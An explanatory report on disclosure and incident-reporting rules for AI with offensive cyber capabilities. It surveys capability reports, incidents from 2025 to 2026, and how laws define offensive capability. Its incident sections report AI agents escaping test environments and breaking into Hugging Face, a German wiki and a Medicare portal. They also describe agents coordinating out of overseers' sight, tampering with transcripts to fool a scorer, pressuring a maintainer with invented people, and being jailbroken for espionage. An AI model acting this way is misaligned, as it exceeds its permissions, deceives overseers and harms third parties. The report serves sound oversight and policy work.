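# Disclosure and incident-reporting rules for AI with offensive cyber capabilities

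## What would developers have to report, and why is it disputed?

Disclosure and incident-reporting rules for AI with offensive cyber capabilities are legal duties to tell a public authority what AI models can do, or have already done, to other people's computers. Some are in force, but many are only proposed. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though each law defines the group differently. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty in American law to make public an alarming new capability that has not yet caused concrete harm. The main dispute is whether developers should have such a duty, at least towards governments.

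An offensive cyber capability is the ability to find, exploit or chain together weaknesses in computer systems without their owner's permission. Suppose a model reads the code of a widely used mail server and notices that a badly formed address makes the program run commands hidden in that address. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day vulnerability as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. The server's maker could use the model's finding to write a fix, but a thief who learned of it first could read the mail of every organisation that runs the server. People call the skill dual-use because it helps both to protect and to attack. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, describes many cyber capabilities as inherently dual-use.

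Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and models do not acquire them at the same pace. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind its Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic had not specifically trained Opus 5 for cyber work and attributed its skill to general improvement. A developer can therefore create an offensive capability unintentionally, and may learn of it only by testing.

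It is unclear whether all this favours attackers. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examined how AI might change nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concluded that no single answer covers the field. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since taken the more pessimistic view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. When Martin (2026) reported this in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Much seems to depend on whether attackers or defenders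 get to a flaw first, and reporting rules are partly an attempt to influence that.

### Four things that people call disclosure

A capability report is a notice to an authority about what a model can do, made whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a developer might report that its new model can break into well-defended mail servers unaided. The developer learns this first, usually from its own tests, but cyber agencies, makers of common software, and companies that run power grids or hospitals need to know so they can prepare defenses. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) sets out a process in which whoever discovers the capability would send evidence to a clearing house, which would sort the reports and pass the important ones to those who can act. Defenders would hear before the public does.

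If a report comes late, defenders lose time to prepare. How much time they have depends on how soon other developers catch up, especially those releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rated the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro level with a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months. The institute cautioned that the pattern might not hold for the largest recent jumps, so five months is a rough guide at best. If a report leaks, thieves learn which company's model is worth stealing.

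An incident report covers an event, such as a model escaping its test environment and getting into a real company's mail server, or a criminal using the model to break into one. The developer may find out first, from its logs, but so may the victim, and outside researchers discovered some cases in 2026. The victim needs to know most urgently, followed by the authority that has to work out who else is exposed. Delay leaves the victim vulnerable while evidence disappears. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that models from four developers reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about a breach by one of its agents. But a leaked report can expose the victim before anyone has fixed the vulnerability.

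California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", while the EU's AI Act requires them to report a "serious incident". A bill before the US Congress would also cover AI behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. This would include some near misses, which are events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so.

When an AI model finds a vulnerability in a mail server, the disclosure concerns the server, not the model. Under the usual practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the server's maker privately and publishes the details after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. A late report leaves the flaw open for longer, and a leak lets attackers use it before a fix exists.

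One test can call for both a capability report and a vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the model GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack chain. OpenAI began notifying the software's maintainers, who needed details of the flaws but didn't need to know about Astra. A government would mainly want to know that a model could find and exploit such flaws, a capability that would remain after these two were fixed.

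Developers also publish accounts of how people have misused their models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the best-known example, Anthropic's November 2025 account of attackers who coordinated AI agents. The developer knows first because it can see the customer's activity, although no developer can see what happens when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Security teams and rival developers need the details, and while they wait, the same method keeps working elsewhere. But publishing too soon warns the attackers that they are being watched. These accounts can be very informative, but they are a poor substitute for an incident report because the developer chooses the case, the timing and the level of detail.

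### How developers find out what a model can do

What a developer can report depends on how thoroughly it has tested its model. The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. A perfect score does not show how much further the model could go, and some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set of tasks from 20 serious and more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

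In expert red-teaming, specialists set the model against realistic targets and see how far it gets. OpenAI's experts chose a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra chained flaws together so that when the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox meant to contain it and ran commands on the computer. It built another chain that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

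Both methods give misleading results if the model refuses the task. Released models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so testers often switch those safeguards off to measure the underlying ability. They also need enough elicitation, which is the effort, tools and prompting that bring out what a model can do, because too little makes a strong model look weak. Even then, the results don't quite measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A novice and a professional hacker would get different amounts of help from the same mail-server flaw.

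OpenAI compares its results with a threshold it calls Critical. A model crosses it if it can, without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model also crosses it if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from start to finish. OpenAI judged that Astra meets the threshold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, was more reserved. It reported that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, since "hardened" has no agreed measure and browsers and company networks are different kinds of target. But if a legal duty depended on that word, whether the duty applied could depend on whose test was used.

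The newest official measurement, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), used a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs without human help, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, so the result does not show that a customer could do the same to a company with a security team watching.

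### Why governments know less than companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would first use their most advanced AI systems internally. OpenAI's Astra fits this prediction. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the judgement on 1 September and released the model later. For at least those weeks, Astra was an internal model, one that its developer tests or uses but has not released.

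Part of the wait is due to caution. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. CSIS notes that, earlier in the year, leading American developers showed their strongest new models only to trusted companies and the US government so that defenders could prepare.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a strong model in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe developers using "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Internal systems may also have access to private code and be able to start training runs. The versions with the fewest restraints are therefore often the ones that outsiders cannot see. Users complain about released models, researchers probe them and journalists write about them, but Kwon and Casper observe that information about an internal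 model gets out only when the company chooses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that developers in general know how their models did on internal evaluations and which safety problems came up along the way, while policymakers often do not.

Governments already get some information about new models' cyber capabilities. In April 2026, OpenAI briefed federal agencies, state governments and allied countries on what a new cyber model could do, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The AI Security Institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. But the model went on sale only days later, and the institute published its findings on 1 December. Four days is enough to establish that a model is dangerous, but not enough for a power company to do much about it.

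It is also not settled what a fuller account of internal models would contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, but says the best way to disclose this information remains uncertain.

### Where people disagree

In Astra's case, a duty to report on first suspicion would have applied on 6 August, a duty to report an established capability around 1 September, and a duty tied to release later still. Reporting on first suspicion gives defenders several more weeks, but it also produces some false alarms and shares sensitive facts with more people. It might also discourage thorough testing, since a company that has not tested for a capability has nothing to report. That worry is one reason for the interest in safe harbours, which are legal promises that a report will not be used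 against whoever makes it, or will be used only in limited ways.

People also disagree about what counts as offensive. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* volunteered that existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, a company that fears penalties may report everything and overwhelm the clearing house, while one that doubts whether a safe harbour covers its report may not report at all. A precise definition is hard to write because attackers and defenders use the same skills. A definition broad enough to cover an attacker's tool will probably also cover the one a mail server's developer uses to check its own code.

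Another dispute is how much to borrow from other sectors. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing, well before any sale. Supporters of early capability reports can reasonably ask why AI should be different. One answer is that describing a drug's side effects does not make them worse, whereas describing a way into a mail server might help somebody break in. Software security and pathogen research both have that problem, so they may be closer precedents than medicines or reactors.

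## What happened in the incidents of 2025 and 2026, and who was told when?

The case for a legal duty to report incidents is weaker if developers already report them promptly. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence on whether they do, and that evidence is mixed. Most of the incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. During tests or training, agents got into other people's computers, or tried to, without being asked to. In one case, human spies used a model deliberately.

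### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed a serious breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents involved were its own.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit known flaws in software. It had switched off the usual safeguards and intended to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

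OpenAI described the warning signs in a technical report published in late August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

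The takeover discovered on 5 July was a near miss. The agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's software, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog within a day, as is ordinary in vulnerability disclosure. The public did not learn the more important news, that agents under test had taken over part of a developer's infrastructure, until August. Even inside OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

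On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a concerned customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a new alarm went off because agents were now attacking OpenAI's systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alarm and the public a day after that. This was quick, but it came about eight weeks after staff first saw agents getting onto the internet.

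### What METR found

In its first public statement, OpenAI said its models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test's solution (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI called these findings preliminary, and its explanation did need correcting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices for six days. The three published their results 36 days after OpenAI's first statement.

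Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret code that counts as proof of success. But they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented a check on how the code was obtained.

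The agents also organised themselves, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack quickly took part, even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical.

Incident investigators depend on transcripts to reconstruct what a model did, but at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with theirs. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which the command shown was not the command that ran. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments meant to fool the scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that agents were trying to deceive people. They could not rule out more thorough tampering, which might leave no trace.

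METR's investigation had limits that a public inquiry might not have accepted. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact anything that was not already public. The company's own handling of the incident was out of scope, so METR could not examine why the run of 27 June had continued. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. An investigator who needs a company's goodwill to be invited back is also in an awkward position, and the investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in OpenAI's report contradicts those conclusions.

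### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German wiki about programming, and used it to pass messages to one another. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 September that two researchers had found more than 15,000 edits there. They found the edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

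OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks, though it is unclear how they found out. OpenAI described the episode as misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend, and promised a framework for disclosing such events. It also filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

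The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, which may be why OpenAI felt no urgency. But the wiki was an early example of agents that should have worked separately finding a place to coordinate, as they also did before the Hugging Face attack. Other developers and evaluators could have used that information in June, if OpenAI had noticed it by then.

### Australia's Medicare portal

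The Australian case is the best documented because the government later published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

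OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs that began after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, about 29 days after noticing the breach and 83 days after it happened. (Press counts of 84 days start from the American date, 18 June.) Earlier in September, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach.

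The government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which compiles press reports. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were not told until nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

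OpenAI's models accessed systems at four agencies in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The public knew by 24 September, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched the handling (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

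The portal's vulnerability stayed open during the wait for a full account, though the agency did not need to know why the agent had broken in before starting to fix it. Waiting is a defensible policy because early findings are often wrong, as the Hugging Face case showed.

### When somebody else runs the test

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The case raises the question of whether the laboratory, which has the logs, or the developer, which knows the model, should report such incidents.

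The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of its own hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

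AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and shut down the tests within about an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its account, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August. This was the fastest complete disclosure of the year, but disclosure was easier for AISI because it has no product to protect and the models that misbehaved belonged to other organisations.

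In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic published a detailed report on its cases.

### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80–90% of the operation, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

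Over about ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, roughly two months after it first detected the attackers. Anthropic did not name the victims, and some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical traces other defenders would need to look for the same attackers.

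### How long did each group wait?

The table gives the delays in days. "Noticing" means noticing by the organisation that ran or supplied the model.

| Case | From event to noticing | From noticing to telling the victim | From noticing to telling a government | From event to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | 1, though the victim had already detected the break-in | No date given | 5 (from Hugging Face); 10 (from OpenAI) |
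| German wiki | No date given | No date given | Commission withheld the date | At least 96 (from outside researchers) |
| Medicare portal | About 54 | About 29 | About 29, as the victim was a government agency | About 97 |
| Gemini | No date given | No date given | No date given | Nearly 60 (after a newspaper's enquiry) |
| AISI's tests | 3 | At most 7 for GitHub | Same day, as AISI is a government body | 10 |
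| Claude espionage | No date given | About 10 or less | About 10 or less | About 59 after noticing |

OpenAI disclosed two of these incidents at very different speeds. It told Hugging Face within about a day and shared preliminary findings with the public the day after. A few weeks later, it did not disclose the Medicare breach for about a month while it completed its investigation. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare breach. A company has less to gain from early disclosure when nobody else knows about a breach, though two cases cannot establish a pattern.

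Outsiders also forced the timing of disclosure in several other cases. Researchers exposed the wiki edits, and a newspaper's questions led to the disclosure of the Gemini case. AISI, which was examining its own tests, was the only government body to discover any of these incidents. It is disputed whether any law required the companies to report them. The list is probably incomplete, since the wiki edits were on the open web for months before any outsider noticed them, and break-ins that leave no public trace would be much harder to find.

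In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack, including how the company had detected it and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI's August report answered both questions, but other facts are still not public. OpenAI has not named a second company whose service the agents used to store stolen material, and METR had to leave out some details of how the internal model was trained. For most of the incidents, there is no public record of when a government first learned of them.

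### Were the models or the test environments at fault?

Thallam, writing in *Lawfare* in November 2026, argued that these incidents were failures of ordinary test-environment security. Much of the evidence fits this view. OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for a service not designed to keep its users apart, and staff let a run continue after an alarm. AISI gave its agents open internet access, did not tell them to leave real people alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It admits it was slow to revisit these choices as models improved. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face activity.

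Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI did, and OpenAI kept quiet about both the wiki and the Medicare portal. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools, but that is hard to reconcile with these timelines.

Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) give a stronger reply to Thallam. They argue that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's experience in early July supports them. Its responders followed ordinary security practice by rebuilding the service, removing the shared credentials and blocking the known weakness, but agents found another way out within two days. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called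 the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Poor security also does not explain why the agents tried such things. Impossible tasks are part of the reason, and developers can fix those. But AISI found that in some runs an agent acted this way even when it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not taking a hacking test.

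Both explanations are probably partly right. Weak test environments gave the agents a route to real systems, and the models' persistence led them to take it. An incident report that described only the faulty environment would help other laboratories secure their tests, but a government would learn little from it about how the same model might behave once customers were using it.

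## How can a rule say which capabilities are offensive?

A duty to report offensive capabilities needs a test for what counts as offensive, and the test can't rest on the skill alone because attackers and defenders use the same one. For example, a mail server might run commands hidden in a badly formed address. To discover the flaw, a model reads the code, traces an incoming address through it, and finds that part of the address reaches a function that runs commands. It then writes an address that triggers the flaw and tries it on a test copy of the server. An engineer at the server's maker wants all of this, including the working attack, because it proves that the flaw is real, shows how serious it is and gives a way to check the fix. A thief wants the same things. Their actions differ only afterwards, when the engineer writes a patch and the thief sends the address to somebody else's server.

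Some skills, such as hiding from security software, seem more clearly offensive, but companies hire specialists to practice them on their own networks as a rehearsal for real attacks. A rule therefore has to draw the line on some other basis, which could be a tool's purpose, a model's size, a list of abilities, test scores, how much help an attacker gets, or how much of an attack runs without people.

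### Purpose and design

Governments have the most experience with defining offensive capabilities by purpose, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control for export. In 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software" to the control list. According to the digital-rights group Access Now, the states had in mind products such as those of FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold software for remote access to computers and phones. In joint comments to the US government, the EFF (2015), another digital-rights group, described wide evidence that such exports helped repressive governments abuse human rights.

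The definition reproduced by Just Security describes intrusion software as "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also extract or change data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that outside instructions can run. The states controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Access Now blames this separation for some of the confusion that followed.

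In May 2015 the US Department of Commerce proposed its own version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. The department said the control covered penetration-testing products, which security teams use to attack their own networks, and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. The department would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities. An American researcher who wanted to send the mail-server attack to the server's maker in Germany might have needed a licence first.

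The department received almost 300 comments. According to its later account in the Federal Register (2021), many commenters said that the wording covered more than the drafters intended, that it burdened legitimate trade, and that the control on technology could cripple security research.

Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, objected more fundamentally to the drafters' attempt to describe a technology without reference to anybody's intentions. A program's "standard" path is whatever its programmers meant it to do, and in general nobody can determine that from the code. Every patch also changes a program's path so that new instructions can run, so the definition covers most of defenders' fixes. The condition about defeating protective measures doesn't narrow the definition much. Attacks that can't get past those measures are already obsolete, and defenders have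 to get past them too, since ransomware uses them to hinder recovery.

The United States renegotiated the text with the other states in 2016 and 2017. The new version focuses on "command and control" of intrusion software and excludes technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) still found many difficult problems in applying export controls to offensive security tools.

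The American rule of 2021 added an exception that allows most exports without a licence. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". The Commerce Department expected about 1,010 shipments a year of newly listed items to qualify for the exception and about 50 to need a licence. The rule took effect in March 2022 and the department finalised it in May, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022).

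The drafters took almost eight years to move from a test based on what a tool is to one based on what its user has permission to do. Permission is a sensible test for a sale, because the seller has a customer to ask about. It is much less useful for a capability report, which a developer might have to make before it has any customers. The older phrase "specially designed" does not help with general-purpose models, since Opus 5 became better at finding bugs even though Anthropic had not specifically trained it for cyber work. The American rule also excludes published software, so it probably would not cover many open-weight models.

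### Training compute

A rule can avoid the word "offensive" by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities.

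By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and a regulator can check it without knowing anything about hacking.

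Compute measures the size of a training run but is a poor guide to any particular skill. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in their ability to write exploits. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that abilities found only in the most advanced models today may later appear in less advanced ones. They may also come from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and a way to organise long tasks. Adding scaffolding requires no training, so a model could become much better at break-ins without any increase in its training compute.

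A compute threshold also covers large models that are poor at hacking. That matters less if the threshold only determines who has to run tests. If it triggered the report itself, it would produce many reports with nothing in them and miss some that mattered.

### A list of capabilities

The 2023 order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" by what it could do. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. One example concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another concerned evading human control. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* quotes the cyber example as "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in "a wide range" of possible targets.

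This is much closer to the skill that worries people. Under the order, a model also met the definition even if its developer added safeguards, so a company could not exempt its model by training it to refuse harmful requests.

But the cyber example doesn't define "offensive" or give a way to measure "powerful" and "a wide range". Defenders have also long automated the discovery of vulnerabilities with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. And the minimum size would exclude a small model trained only to write exploits.

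*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that future definitions recognise defensive uses, cover more abilities, such as social engineering, and specify the level at which a risk becomes serious. It also suggests that information beyond capabilities may be worth sharing, such as a model's propensity to cause extreme harm.

OpenAI's tests show why a model's propensity to attack matters as well as its capability. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a simulation in which a model given a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra, the stronger hacker, never did. Both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Ranking the models by capability alone would put Astra first and would not show this difference in behavior.

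### Test thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks replace words like "powerful" with levels that a model can reach in testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Critical, the level that Astra reached, is stricter, and one of its two criteria refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

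Test thresholds address the skill itself, can apply before release, and can cover a small model as easily as a large one. But their wording is less precise than it looks. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said its High capability level includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model could do that without automating anything from end to end. If one company can describe the same level in two ways, a regulator who copied either description would soon face disputes with other companies over what it means.

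OpenAI also sets its levels with catastrophe in mind. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that made small thefts much more common could do a great deal of harm without causing a disaster on that scale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. Anthropic grades cyber offence in tiers in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in response to California's law. In the scaling policy, Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that others might have a very different idea of a good risk assessment.

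Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, and it says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but criticizes the framework for still depending on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

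All three companies largely decide for themselves whether their models have reached the level. This is tolerable while the result affects only the company's own safeguards. If the result triggered a legal duty, the company would have a reason to prefer a test less likely to show that its model had reached the level.

### What the test set-up does to the score

A test can easily understate a model's capabilities, even by accident. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give help it should withhold. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so an evaluator who left the refusals on might have concluded that Sol was the more dangerous model. But OpenAI's published hacking scores are far higher for Astra than for Sol. Astra's scores come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, a programme for defenders, and ordinary customers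 do not get that version.

A model's offensive capabilities also depend on its tools. A model that can only write text might describe an attack correctly and still fail, because it cannot run the attack, read the error message and try again. OpenAI's Critical definition refers to a "tool-augmented model", so it includes tools but doesn't specify which ones.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If it has a probability *p* of exploiting a flaw on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 7%, the score is 7% for one try and about 52% for ten. Both figures are correct, but the higher one seems closer to what a defender would face, because attackers can usually try again and the fastest successful run in the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $50.

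A model might also do worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it would then either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. A law could adopt the second approach by treating a model as above the threshold unless its developer can show otherwise. OpenAI did something similar when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Such a law would remove the reward for weak testing but cause more false alarms.

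### Uplift to an attacker

A model's high score is not necessarily alarming if attackers can already do the same thing without the model, so the alternative is to measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what attackers can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses this idea in describing cyber offence as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

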